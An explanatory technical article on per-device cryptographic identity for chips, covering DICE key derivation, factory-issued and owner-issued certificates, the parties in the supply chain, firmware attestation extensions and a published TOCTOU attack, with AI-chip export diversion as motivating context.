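# Per-device cryptographic identity for chips: DICE, factory key provisioning and certificate authorities at scale

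## What a device identity is and who issues it

A device identity is a credential that lets a particular chip prove over a network which chip it is. It consists of a secret inside the chip and a statement in which a trusted party, usually the manufacturer, vouches for whoever holds that secret. Routers, personal computers, industrial controllers and many data-center processors carry such identities. One common way to build them is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme for chip makers from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body for security standards. In DICE, every key the chip uses to identify itself is derived from a single random value.

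A device identity is meant to let someone who receives a message from a machine in another country verify that one specific, genuine chip sent it. The recipient cannot see the chip and may have no reason to trust the people who run it.

### Why a serial number or a shared key is not enough

Manufacturers already give each unit a serial number, on a label and often in memory, but anyone who can read the number can repeat it. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), an attacker can change or copy an identifier in flash memory, and if the copy is faithful, the owner may be unable to tell that an intruder's device has replaced the real one.

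Labels are even weaker. In a case that American prosecutors made public in March 2026, cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers (Fortune, 2026). The real servers had allegedly already left for China, and prosecutors say the same dummies later fooled a U.S. Department of Commerce audit.

A secret key is better than an identifying number because its holder can prove possession without revealing it. The cheapest arrangement would put the same key into every unit of a product line, but that key could show at most that some unit in the line had answered, not which one. England, Marochko and colleagues (2016), in *RIoT*, the Microsoft paper from which DICE grew, note that anyone who extracts and clones a device's key can impersonate the device. With a shared key, anyone who extracts it from one unit can impersonate them all. The maker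 then has no good fix, because customers who stop accepting the key to block the impostor also lock out every genuine unit. Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020), in *The Lazarus Effect*, describe a similar problem in software, where an attacker can reuse one flaw against many devices that run identical code.

If each chip has its own secret, a leaked secret compromises only that chip. A remote party still needs a way to check a secret it should not know. The manufacturer could keep a list of all the secrets, as England and colleagues assume in their simplest example, and the TCG still describes a similar variant of DICE for very constrained devices. But anyone who can check a chip this way can also impersonate it, and the list becomes a target for theft.

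### Keys, certificates and where they are kept

Public-key cryptography removes that difficulty. The chip holds a *key pair*, which consists of a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It uses the private key to compute a *signature* over a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but the public key isn't enough to produce one.

To test a chip's identity, a challenger sends it a nonce, which is a large random number. The chip signs the nonce and returns the result, and the challenger checks the signature against the public key it expects. Each nonce is used only once, so a recording of an earlier answer will not pass the check.

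A counterfeiter can generate key pairs too, so the challenger also needs to know whose public key it has. A *certificate* is a signed document that binds a public key to a name. Device certificates usually follow X.509, the format also used for websites. According to the TCG, they typically contain the model name, the serial number, the public key, and the signature of a recognised authority, called a *certificate authority* (CA). A manufacturer normally arranges its CAs in tiers. A root CA signs certificates for intermediate CAs, which sign the device certificates. Somebody who trusts only the root can then check each signature in this *chain*, from the device certificate up to the root.

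CAs keep their private keys in *hardware security modules* (HSMs), tamper-resistant appliances that sign with a key without releasing it. An intruder who takes over a computer connected to an HSM may be able to misuse the key while the access lasts, but should not be able to copy it.

The chip also needs somewhere to hide the secret. Many designs use *fuses*, memory cells that the factory can program once and nobody can reset. England and colleagues set the secret's minimum size at 256 bits. That allows about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess, provided that the factory's random numbers are truly random.

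A device identity establishes which chip is answering, but not what code the chip runs. *Attestation* is a device's signed statement about its identity, code and configuration. As the device starts, each piece of code takes a *measurement* of the next (a cryptographic hash that serves as a short fingerprint) before running it. The *verifier* checks the statement and compares the measurements with the values it expects for good software. Attestation depends on identity because, as the TCG points out, the proof is worth little if a compromised device can pass off a healthy device's identity and evidence as its own.

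### The manufacturer's identity and the owner's

The usual vocabulary comes from 802.1AR, a standard that IEEE first published in 2009. The current edition (IEEE, 2018) defines a secure device identifier as a private key, a certificate that names the device and contains the matching public key, and the chain of certificates up to an authority that the verifier already trusts. A maintenance revision, *P802.1AR-2018-Rev*, reached its first draft in October 2025.

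The standard distinguishes identities by who issues them:

- The manufacturer creates the *initial device identity* (IDevID) before the device ships. Its certificate has a very long validity period, so that it does not limit the life of the device.
- The owner can add one or more *local device identities* (LDevIDs), typically when the device first joins the owner's network. An LDevID can reuse the private key of the IDevID or have a fresh one.

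The TCG compares the IDevID to the serial number plate on a product and the LDevID to a company's own asset tag. Other standards bodies use these terms too. In industrial automation, the OPC Foundation's *5.1 Device Identity* requires every device to have an IDevID as proof of its origin.

IEEE gives an example of how an IDevID and an LDevID work together. A new device presents its IDevID, and the customer's network administrator checks the supplier, device type and serial number in it against information from the supplier. This confirms that the supplier shipped this unit to this customer and that nobody diverted it on the way. The customer's CA then issues an LDevID, whose fields can record what the device may do on the network. The customer can then manage the device under its own names and rules.

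Only the owner vouches for an LDevID certificate, so a party that does not trust the owner learns little from it unless it can also see the IDevID and proof that both belong to the same chip. However, the IDevID makes the device easy to track. The TCG calls it inherently not privacy-preserving and considers it suitable for routers and industrial equipment, but often a poor default for phones and personal computers.

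### The parties, and what each could do if dishonest

Even a well-designed identity depends on the people who handle the chip. The table follows a chip from design to the point where another party checks its identity.

| Party | Its part | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the circuit and the first code that runs; usually controls the CA | Certify keys that no genuine chip holds; keep copies of secrets; build in a hidden way to read them |
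| Foundry | Makes the silicon wafers | Alter the circuit; make more chips than the designer ordered and sell them |
| Packaging and test contractor | Encloses the chips and runs the testers, which often also install secrets | Record secrets as they go in; obtain certificates for rejected chips or for keys that exist only in software |
| System builder | Mounts chips on boards and in servers | Swap or divert chips; keep false records of which chip went where |
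| Operator | Runs the machines and controls access to them | Open a chip to extract its secret; pass challenges on to a chip elsewhere; issue misleading LDevIDs |
| Verifier | Checks identities and attestations | Approve chips that failed, reject chips that passed, or track their owners |

The designer's abuses are probably the hardest to detect, because a certificate for a fictitious chip passes every cryptographic check. To address this, IEEE requires a supplier that claims conformance to publish the policies under which its CA issues and revokes certificates. The supplier must also disclose how it generates and installs the private keys, and what it plans to do if those keys or the CA's own credentials are compromised. Customers can examine these disclosures, but can't tell from them whether the supplier follows its own rules.

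The test contractor could steal the secret as it enters the chip. IEEE warns that if the chip cannot generate its own key, an eavesdropper between the key generator and the chip could acquire the secret, and the chip has no earlier secret to protect the transfer with. IEEE therefore recommends that devices generate their keys internally. This prevents the simplest form of theft, but a dishonest contractor could still ask the CA to certify a key that never came from a chip.

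The TCG offers system builders platform certificates, which are signed documents that describe a finished product and its components. Each company that later changes the product can add its own signed certificate, linked to the previous one, to create a record of who changed what. The record relies on companies to report their own changes, so it may omit dishonest ones.

IEEE forbids remote access to a device's signing function and wants only trusted components to use it, so that one device cannot answer on behalf of another. These rules work well against an outside hacker but less well against the operator, who has the most time and the closest access. An operator who owns the machine can choose much of its software and take a chip to a laboratory.

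One company may also hold several of these roles. Google, for example, designs AI chips and operates them in its own data centers. An outsider checking such a chip must rely on certificates from the company being checked, unless an independent party has witnessed part of the process.

### Where DICE came from

The TCG began in 1999, under another name, to develop the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a small security processor, traditionally a separate chip on the circuit board, that stores keys, signs with them and records measurements in protected registers. TPMs are common in personal computers and servers.

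England and colleagues identified two cases where a TPM is unsuitable. One is a tiny connected device, for which a TPM would add too much cost and power consumption. The other is the TPM itself, which contains complex software that needs updates in the field and is unlikely to have a second TPM to help it recover after a compromise.

RIoT (short for "Robust Internet-of-Things"), the design England and colleagues propose, needs very little hardware: a secret unique to the device, a small piece of unchangeable code that runs first, and a mechanism that hides the secret from all later code until the next restart. The first code combines the secret with a measurement of the code that follows and passes only the result to that code. A TPM isolates its keys but keeps them available for use. RIoT also limits how long its most valuable keys exist, creating them during startup and erasing them before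 the early code passes on control. England and colleagues argue that a foundation this simple can realistically be free of exploitable bugs, and that it should add nothing to the parts cost of any device powerful enough to run network software.

The TCG standardised the hardware foundation as DICE. According to Microsoft (2017), makers of flash memory, microcontrollers and larger integrated chips had made public announcements about DICE by August 2017. Huber and colleagues name the microcontroller makers NXP and Microchip among the adopters. *Device Identity with DICE and RIoT* (England, Aigner and colleagues, 2017) describes how DICE devices could identify themselves with ordinary X.509 certificates.

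In DICE, hardware hides the original secret, but the device's software must protect the keys derived from it. A TPM keeps its private keys hidden even from the device that uses it. Designers who want similar protection can add the TCG's DICE Protection Environment, a shielded store for the derived secrets, but this requires more hardware or firmware.

DICE's small size is useful in large machines too. A server contains many smaller computers, such as disk controllers, network cards and graphics accelerators, each with its own firmware. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) describes a server that uses a TPM for its operating system's secrets and DICE for its peripherals' firmware. Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside data-center chips, also builds on DICE. In September 2025 the TCG updated a specification that connects DICE to SPDM, a protocol that components inside a server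 use to authenticate one another, and in January 2026 it updated the DICE specification for attestation.

### Why AI chips raise the question now

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it now has reason to track where each chip is. The dummy servers with the borrowed stickers come from a case in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert U.S. AI technology unlawfully (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The technology was worth about $2.5 billion, and one of the three, a contractor, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A dummy server has no certified key to answer a fresh challenge, so an inspector who tested keys instead of reading labels would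 have been much harder to fool. The test would not have been conclusive, because the conspirators could have tried to relay the challenge to the real machines in China, and a valid answer does not reveal where a chip is. Still, most proposals for tracking AI chips need some version of this test, which works only if each chip left the factory with its own secret and an honestly issued certificate.

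## How DICE derives a chain of keys from one secret

A DICE chip stores one secret, called the *unique device secret* (UDS). Each time it starts, the chip computes its other identity secrets by mixing an existing secret with a measurement of the code that will run next. The resulting keys therefore depend on both the chip and its firmware.

### One boot, step by step

The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the start of the process:

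1. The chip resets, and DICE starts with read access to the UDS.
2. DICE measures Layer 0, the code that will run directly after it. It may also measure hardware state and settings that affect how Layer 0 runs.
3. DICE mixes the UDS and the measurement in a one-way function. The result is the *compound device identifier* (CDI), which is a secret despite its name.
4. DICE disables access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory.
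5. DICE writes the CDI where only Layer 0 can reach it, and starts Layer 0.

Because the function is one-way, Layer 0 cannot work back from the CDI to the UDS, even if it knows its own measurement.

The mechanism in step 4 is a *latch*, which, once closed, opens only at a reset. Chip makers can build it in several ways. The UDS can sit in memory that allows a single read, or the hardware can allow reads only while the processor is executing DICE's own instructions. Or a separate secure processor can run DICE and have sole access to the UDS. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, in *DICE?*, used an STMicroelectronics microcontroller that enters a protected mode after each reset. The UDS lies in a region of flash memory that the processor can read only in that mode, and any later read returns zero.

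DICE must also start exactly the code it measured. If it measured one copy of Layer 0 and started another, an attacker could tamper with the second. Tao and colleagues therefore have DICE load Layer 0 into working memory, then measure and start that copy.

DICE doesn't check in any of these steps whether Layer 0 is good code. Malware gets a CDI too, but a different one from the CDI the genuine code would get. Many chips add *secure boot*, which runs only code with a valid signature from the manufacturer. Secure boot alone still accepts an old signed version with known flaws, but DICE gives that version different keys from the new one.

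### Two ways to mix the secret

The TCG gives two formulas for the CDI:

`CDI = H(UDS || H(L0))`

`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(L0))`

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, L0 is the code of Layer 0, and the double bar joins two values end to end. HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key with a message by hashing twice, using the key each time. Manufacturers may use either formula because the choice does not affect interoperability.

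The TCG considers HMAC better than a plain hash for protecting the UDS. It rates HMAC's security strength as equal to the output length in bits, and a plain hash's as only about half that. With a 256-bit output, an attacker would therefore need roughly 2^256 operations against HMAC and 2^128 against a plain hash.

The lower figure reflects the difficulty of finding a *collision*, a pair of inputs with the same hash. Recovering a UDS from a CDI is harder than that, so the plain formula is probably stronger than the comparison suggests. Still, HMAC, unlike an ordinary hash, was designed to take a secret key. With SHA-256, someone who has the hash of a secret followed by a message can compute the hash of that secret followed by certain longer messages, without knowing the secret. DICE's fixed-length inputs prevent this attack, but HMAC prevents it for inputs of any length.

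Neither formula protects against a weak inner hash H(L0), because two programs with the same measurement would get the same CDI.

### From one layer to the next

Layer 0 can repeat the procedure with its CDI in place of the UDS. If CDI_0 is the secret that Layer 0 received, it measures Layer 1 and computes

`CDI_1 = HMAC(CDI_0, H(L1))`

It then erases CDI_0 and starts Layer 1 with CDI_1. Layer 1 can do the same for Layer 2, and so on up to the operating system or application. Each CDI depends on the chip, the layer that receives it and every measured layer below. The UDS is the only secret the device needs to keep in durable storage, as Mihalcea notes in slides on attestation.

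The erasure is as important as the measurement. In *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud*, Ozga, Sagmeister and colleagues (2023) warn that, in a similar design of their own, malicious code with access to the previous state could build a new chain from it and leave out its own measurement.

Some early layers cannot protect a secret from the code they start. In OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, an early boot stage signs the attestation chain and must wipe its secrets before handing over control. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the chip therefore has to restart whenever the operating system needs a new chain. A layer that stays active, such as an operating-system kernel or a hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines), may need its CDI to start further programs, so it has to protect the CDI from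 those programs for as long as the layer runs.

### Turning a secret into a key pair

Layer 0 computes a key pair from its CDI so that remote parties have something they can check. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is essentially a large number, and a fixed calculation turns it into the public key. Devices normally pick that number at random and store it. Layer 0 instead derives it by running the CDI through a *key derivation function* (KDF), a one-way function that turns one secret into others. The same CDI always gives the same key pair, so the device can delete the private key and recompute it at the next boot.

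In the scheme that Microsoft's RIoT introduced, and that Tao and colleagues implement, Layer 0 computes two key pairs:

`DeviceID key pair = KDF(CDI_0)`

`alias key pair = KDF(CDI_0, H(L1))`

The DeviceID key pair serves as the chip's IDevID, and the manufacturer certifies its public key once, normally in the factory. At each boot, Layer 0 uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate for the alias public key. Layer 1 receives only the alias key pair and this certificate, and signs the verifier's challenges with the alias private key. The verifier follows the signatures from the alias key to the DeviceID key and then to the manufacturer.

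The alias key is itself evidence about the firmware, because an honest chip can derive the key only after measuring that firmware. The TCG calls this *implicit* attestation. How much a verifier can infer from a key depends on the key's place in the chain. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware, points out that different measurements go into each key, so the certificate issuer chooses what a certificate covers by choosing which key to certify.

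The damage from a theft also depends on where the stolen secret sits in the chain. A thief with an alias private key can impersonate one chip running one version of the firmware. A thief with CDI_0 can also compute the DeviceID key and, because measurements are not secret, the alias key for any Layer 1. The thief can then make the chip appear to run whatever firmware the verifier expects. A thief with the UDS can compute every key in the scheme, including those for future firmware.

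### Two chips, three firmware releases

Suppose chips A and B have different UDS values and both go through three releases. Release 2 replaces only Layer 1, and release 3 replaces only Layer 0. In the table, D stands for a DeviceID key and K for an alias key.

| Release | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Keys on chip A | Keys on chip B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 | D-A1, K-A1 | D-B1, K-B1 |
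| 2 | Version 1 | Version 2 | D-A1, K-A2 | D-B1, K-B2 |
| 3 | Version 2 | Version 2 | D-A2, K-A3 | D-B2, K-B3 |

The two chips never share a key, although they always run identical code. After release 2, Layer 0 still has the certified DeviceID key, so it signs a certificate for the new alias key without involving the manufacturer's certificate authority. After release 3, each chip has a DeviceID key that nobody has certified.

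If the operator puts chip A back on release 1, the chip derives the same key, K-A1, again. A verifier that still accepts K-A1 will accept the downgraded chip, so it has to stop accepting keys for releases no longer considered safe.

If malware replaced Layer 1, D-A1 would stay the same, but the genuine Layer 0 would give the malware a different alias key and a certificate containing the malware's measurement. If malware replaced Layer 0, it would get a different CDI_0 and could not compute D-A1.

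The next table shows how changing each part of the system affects each value. The last column assumes that, at reset, someone has opened the chip's debug port, an interface for inspecting a running processor.

| Value | New Layer 0 | New Layer 1 | Debug port open at reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored UDS | Same | Same | Same, but DICE cannot read it |
| CDI_0 | Changes | Same | Unrelated to the normal value |
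| DeviceID key | Changes | Same | Unrelated to the normal key |
| CDI_1 | Changes | Changes | Unrelated to the normal value |
| Alias key | Changes | Changes | Unrelated to the normal key |

The TCG requires that any attempt to read the UDS in debug mode fail or return an unrelated value, such as all zeros. If DICE then uses the zeros, every chip with the same Layer 0 derives the same CDI_0, which anyone with a copy of the code can calculate. This is harmless as long as nobody certifies the resulting DeviceID key.

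Software may also open the debug port after DICE has finished. By then the latch protects the UDS, but the CDIs and keys from the current boot are the same ones the device uses in normal operation. The layer that opens the port should first erase any of them still in memory.

### Why a Layer 0 update is expensive

The DeviceID key survives firmware updates to Layer 1 and above, but an update to Layer 0 changes it. Some secondary guides omit this exception, possibly because early descriptions of the scheme, such as Microsoft's 2017 slides, introduced DeviceID as a stable long-term identifier.

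Changing keys is often an advantage. If a bug in Layer 0 leaks CDI_0, the corrected version gets a new CDI that the attacker cannot compute without the UDS. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* describes this as automatic re-keying. But the factory certificate still names the old DeviceID key, and Tao and colleagues warn that issuing new certificates for devices in the field may mean decommissioning or recalling them.

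A manufacturer can prevent updates from disrupting the device's identity by making Layer 0 small and permanent, for example by putting it in read-only memory. The TCG used to call Layer 0 "first mutable code" but renamed it "first measured code" because it need not be changeable. If Layer 0 is permanent, however, the manufacturer cannot fix its bugs during the life of the chip.

### What the hardware must guarantee

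The TCG requires UDS values to be statistically unique and uncorrelated, so that knowing some chips' secrets does not help an attacker guess another's. Sequential values, for example, would be unique but correlated. Only DICE may read the UDS, and no other entity may use it as an identity value.

The length of the UDS limits the strength of every secret and key derived from it. An elliptic-curve key on the P-384 curve normally offers about 192 bits of security, but if the chip derives it from a 128-bit UDS, an attacker can try all 2^128 possible UDS values instead of attacking the curve. The current specification calls for a length that matches best practice but doesn't set a number of bits.

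An *immutable* DICE cannot change after manufacturing, which suits simple devices. An *updatable* DICE can be changed by its manufacturer through a secure process. The TCG allows this because the startup code of complex processors may need repairs.

DICE measures Layer 0 but is not itself measured. The TCG states that changes to DICE do not normally affect the CDI, and it recommends that updates leave the CDI unchanged so that the chip keeps its identity. Customers must therefore trust the update process. A dishonest manufacturer, or a thief with its update-signing key, could install a version of DICE that copies out the UDS or reports false measurements, without changing the chip's DeviceID key. Making DICE immutable removes this risk after manufacture, but it also means that flaws in DICE cannot be fixed.

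### What Google's profile adds

The TCG leaves several design choices open, including exactly what to measure and how to use the CDI. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* specifies many of these details, although Google does not present it as a formal standard. According to Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm processors, Google has been moving to require the profile in Android.

The profile defines five inputs for each layer:

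- *Code*: a hash of the program that will run next.
- *Configuration*: security settings, such as which debug features are on.
- *Authority*: a hash that represents whoever may sign firmware for the device, for example the manufacturer's public key.
- *Mode*: one byte that stands for normal, debug, recovery or not configured.
- *Hidden inputs*: optional values that affect the secrets but appear in no certificate.

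From these inputs the device derives two CDIs. In simplified form:

`attestation CDI = KDF(UDS, H(code || configuration || authority || mode || hidden))`

`sealing CDI = KDF(UDS, H(authority || mode || hidden))`

Later layers use the previous CDI of the same kind in place of the UDS. The attestation CDI changes with every software update, as attestation requires. *Sealing* means encrypting data so that only the same device in an acceptable state can read it. If the sealing key changed with every update, the device would be locked out of its own files, so the sealing CDI leaves out the code and configuration and stays the same across updates. However, any program that the authority has signed gets the same sealing secret, including old versions with known bugs. The profile therefore depends on secure boot for sealing, and describes an optional hardware function that prevents old versions from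 reading data sealed by newer ones.

The profile also changes which key the factory certifies. DICE derives a key pair directly from the UDS before it closes the latch, and the manufacturer certifies its public key. At each boot, DICE derives a second key pair from the attestation CDI, signs a certificate for it with the first private key, and then destroys that private key. An update to Layer 0 changes only the second key pair, so the factory certificate remains valid, and DICE signs a certificate for the new pair at the next boot.

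This solves the Layer 0 problem but makes DICE larger, because it must also derive key pairs and produce certificates. Google suggests reserving about 8 kilobytes of read-only memory for it, not counting the cryptographic functions. Any bug in that code is hard or impossible to fix. Designers can also run the profile as firmware on top of a standard DICE, using the CDI in place of the UDS, but then changing that firmware invalidates the factory certificate, just as a Layer 0 update does in the DeviceID scheme.

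Google's DICE profile requires a Unique Device Secret (UDS) of at least 256 bits, conditioned from at least 512 bits of raw randomness. A chip that has no UDS yet uses zeros instead. This lets the factory test the DICE code against predictable results, but it must check afterwards that the chip no longer produces them.

### Keeping CDIs away from the firmware

In the schemes described so far, each layer handles its CDI directly. A bug in one layer can expose the secret, and so can ordinary memory management, such as writing memory to disk before hibernating. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment* (2024), a draft for public review, moves the secrets into an isolated component that does the derivation and signing itself.

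Firmware outside the environment holds only a *handle*, which refers to a CDI without revealing it. The startup code gives the environment the UDS and the measurement of the first firmware layer, and passes the handle it gets back to that layer. The first layer sends the environment this handle and the measurement of the second layer, and passes the new handle to the second layer. To answer a challenge, the second layer sends its handle and the challenge to the environment, which returns a signature. Each handle works for only one command and in one communication session, and the environment then issues a new one if the caller needs it. A stolen handle is therefore much less useful to an attacker than a stolen CDI.

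The environment can also seal data to firmware that the device is not running yet. Before an update, a program can encrypt a file for the measurement it expects after the update. It cannot decrypt the file until the device has booted the new firmware.

The draft sets no minimum strength for the isolation. A separate security processor qualifies, and so does an ordinary operating-system kernel with hardware memory protection, although the kernel gives an attacker far more code to search for flaws. A buyer who learns only that a product has a DICE Protection Environment therefore knows little about how well it guards the CDIs. According to the draft, the environment also doesn't fully make up for vulnerable firmware, since an intruder who controls a layer can send the same commands as that layer.

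Trusted Firmware's *DICE Protection Environment* describes an implementation in progress. The implementation derives its first CDI from the UDS, the chip's lifecycle state (which records, for example, whether the chip has left the factory), and the first firmware that runs after the read-only code. A companion TCG specification, last updated in December 2025, covers the hardware interface between the environment and the firmware that uses it.

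### What a mathematical proof covers

The whole chain depends on a small amount of early code, so Tao and colleagues wrote that code, DICE and Layer 0, in a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program, then translated it to C. They proved that the code computes the specified keys and certificates, has no memory errors, and does not copy secrets directly into its outputs. They also proved that neither the order of its instructions nor its pattern of memory access depends on a secret, which defeats attackers who infer secrets from timing.

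The verified DICE came to 205 lines of C and the verified Layer 0 to 5,051. About two thirds of the Layer 0 source, including proofs, deals with the certificate format. On the STMicroelectronics microcontroller, the verified DICE ran in 689 milliseconds, against 786 for a conventional version, and the verified Layer 0 ran in 208, against 313. Verification did not cause the speedup; the two versions used different signature algorithms and certificate libraries. The code size was almost the same, so on this chip at least, verification did not make performance worse.

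The proof does not cover the 815 lines of C and 38 lines of assembly that connect DICE to the particular chip, including the code for the latch. The verified program calls a function to disable access to the UDS, but on this microcontroller the function is empty, and an unverified bootloader closes the latch by leaving the protected mode. A mistake in that code could expose the UDS without contradicting the proof. Tao and colleagues also trust the verification tools, the C compiler (unless a developer uses a certified one) and the manufacturer's certificate authority. They exclude theft of secrets during manufacture and attacks that disturb the chip electrically or read it with an electron microscope.

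### Malware that arrives after the measurement

Even a flawless DICE measures each layer only at startup. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) examines what happens if an attacker takes over the top layer once it is running. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap between inspecting something and relying on it.

At that point the device has already passed its measurement, and the top layer holds a valid alias private key. The researchers showed that malware could keep this key and use it after a restart. DICE measured the altered firmware and derived a different alias key, but the malware answered the verifier with the old one. Attestation still succeeded because the verifier could not tell that the key no longer matched the firmware.

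They demonstrated this remotely on an nRF52840, a low-power Bluetooth microcontroller, using a memory bug they had planted in the software. A real attacker would need to find such a bug and obtain a copy of the firmware. Both are plausible for small connected devices, whose software often lacks standard defences. The researchers cite a survey of 20 operating systems for such devices, of which three could prevent the processor from executing data as code and none randomised the layout of memory. They did not test machines that run Linux or Windows, so their experiment does not show how easy the attack would be on a server. But the same weakness exists wherever the running firmware can read its own alias key.

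Hristozov and colleagues discuss several remedies and consider two suitable for most uses. The first adds a value that is new at each boot, such as a counter or a number from the verifier, to the derivation of the attestation key, so a key from an earlier boot fails the check. In the second, the top layer attests to the verifier as soon as it starts, then deletes the key before it exposes any network services that an attacker could exploit. Both need storage that survives a restart, and both require a restart for every new attestation, which can be awkward for a machine in constant use. A designer using the first should add the new value only after deriving the DeviceID key, or the certified key would also change at every boot. In Google's profile, the hidden inputs can include a counter for rotating keys.

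Fixing the bug also works, because the updated firmware gets a new alias key. The researchers conclude that a device is still running malware if it then fails to attest with the new key. But somebody has to discover the bug first. The researchers also recommend memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent many bugs of this kind, but developers would have to rewrite a large amount of existing code.

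A DICE Protection Environment should also prevent malware from reusing old keys, because the alias private key never enters memory the malware can read. After a restart, the environment would derive a key for the altered firmware, and the verifier would detect the change. Until that restart, the malware could still request valid signatures through the layer it controls.

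## The certificates that data-center chips carry

An alias key depends on the firmware that a chip measured, but a verifier can't identify that firmware from the key alone. So when one layer of a DICE device signs a certificate for the next layer's public key, it includes its measurements of that layer in the certificate, where the verifier can read them. Without these measurements, the verifier would need a list of every alias key it expects, which would have ten million entries for a fleet of a million chips that has gone through ten firmware releases.

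### How a certificate describes firmware

X.509 certificates can carry *extensions*, extra fields that standards bodies and companies define. Each type of extension has an object identifier (OID), a registered number by which software recognises the format. The main DICE extension is called DiceTcbInfo and has the number 2.23.133.5.4.1. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the set of components on which a system's security depends. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft that the group released for public review in July 2026, defines these fields:

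| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| vendor, model, type, layer, index | Which component the measurement concerns, and its place in the boot sequence |
| fwids | One or more hashes of firmware or settings, each with the name of the hash algorithm |
| version | The name of the firmware revision |
| svn | The security version number |
| flags, flagsMask | Operating conditions, such as whether someone can debug the component |
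| vendorInfo | Any other state that the vendor wants to report |
| integrityRegisters | Named lists of hashes |

Every field is optional, so two chips can both follow the specification and report very different amounts of information.

The hash identifies the exact code and changes with every release. The *security version number* changes less often, because a manufacturer typically raises it only when a release closes a security hole. Suppose releases 7 and 8 have the number 3, and release 9 fixes a serious bug and has the number 4. A verifier that requires at least 4 will reject releases 7 and 8 and will accept release 10 without having seen its hash. But the verifier then relies on the manufacturer to assign these numbers honestly and to raise them when it should.

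The flags report nine conditions. Most have negative names, such as "not configured", "not secure" and "not immutable", so that a 1 is usually a warning. The debug flag is set to 1 if someone can debug the component. A 0 is harder to interpret, because the certificate may also contain a mask that marks which flags have a meaning:

| Mask bit for debug | Debug flag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Debug mode is active |
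| 1 | 0 | Debug mode is not active |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | Unknown |

If the certificate has flags but no mask, the verifier treats every flag as meaningful. A verifier that ignores a mask when there is one could mistake "unknown" for "debugging is off".

A separate extension holds a *universal entity ID* (UEID), which identifies the device that contains the private key. The UEID stays the same when the alias keys change, so an operator can use it to look up the device in an inventory. The operator can trust the UEID only as much as it trusts the certificate's signer.

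### Why the description has to match the key

The draft requires a layer to report every value that influenced the next layer's CDI, except values that physically cannot change. The CDI must change if and only if at least one reported value changes. Without this rule, a chip could present two different alias keys with identical descriptions. For example, turning on debug mode leaves the firmware the same, but the chip mixes the debug setting into the CDI, so the key changes. The verifier can see why only if the certificate includes the debug flag. A layer can also withhold the CDI when the next component is in an abnormal state.

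Each layer signs the certificate that describes the layer above it. Malware in the runtime firmware therefore cannot falsify its own description, but malware in a lower layer can falsify the description of every layer above it. The Trusted Computing Group therefore expects a verifier to evaluate the lower layers before drawing any conclusion about the higher ones.

The group also recommends marking DiceTcbInfo as *critical*. Under X.509, software must reject a certificate that contains a critical extension it does not understand. Without that marking, ordinary web software might check the signatures, skip the firmware hashes and accept a chip that runs vulnerable code.

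### Four kinds of DICE certificate

A chip that signs certificates for its own layers acts as a small certificate authority, which the TCG calls an *embedded CA*. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a companion draft from the same day in July, sets rules for four kinds of certificate:

| Kind | Whose authority it must lead back to | Whether its key may sign certificates |
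|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The manufacturer or another company in the supply chain | Only if it also serves as an embedded CA |
| LDevID | The owner | Only if it also serves as an embedded CA |
| Embedded CA | An outside CA, directly or through another embedded CA | Yes |
| Attestation | An outside CA, directly or through an embedded CA | Only if it also serves as an embedded CA |

Each certificate contains a purpose identifier, such as "initial identity" or "local attestation", so a verifier can reject a key used for the wrong purpose. A chip's embedded CA may sign certificates but not revocation lists, so the chip cannot revoke the identities it has issued.

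A manufacturer may use the same name in the IDevID certificates of a whole class of devices, in which case a verifier has to tell units apart by the public key, the serial number or the UEID. Verifiers are also advised not to rely on the name fields for claims about firmware, even though manufacturers may put firmware identifiers there.

Many chips have no trusted clock, so they cannot choose a sensible expiry date for a certificate. By convention, they write the last second of the year 9999, which in X.509 means the certificate has no defined expiry. For the start date, they can use a known moment in the recent past, such as the firmware's build time.

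Software written for the earlier profiles may need changes. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) puts the purpose identifiers in the certificate-policies extension, but the 2026 draft puts them in another standard extension, Extended Key Usage, so a verifier that checks only the old location would not find them. The 2020 edition also requires every embedded-CA certificate to give the address of a revocation list, while the draft only recommends it. The draft also defines new media types, which are labels that let a server send DICE certificates to software that can evaluate the firmware evidence.

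### What the July 2026 draft changes

The draft version 1.3 of the attestation architecture keeps the basic design of version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024). The most visible addition is the integrityRegisters field. The older format has a plain list of hashes, which suits a single piece of firmware that the chip measures once. An integrity register can hold a running record, such as startup events or updates applied while the device runs. Each register has a name or a number, so a verifier can match it with the expected value even if the two lists are in different orders. A register can also hold hashes of the same input under several algorithms, which should make it easier to change algorithms.

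The existing fields keep their numbers, so a verifier built for version 1.3 can still read them in older certificates. An older verifier may reject a certificate that contains the new field.

Version 1.3 also formally requires reporting every value behind the CDI. Version 1.1 has the same sentence with a lower-case "must", which carries less force in TCG specifications than the capitalised word. The new version omits the long chapter on the roles of device, manufacturer and verifier, and refers readers to a separate TCG framework from November 2025. Version 1.3 is still a draft and could change, and the TCG warns against designing products from it.

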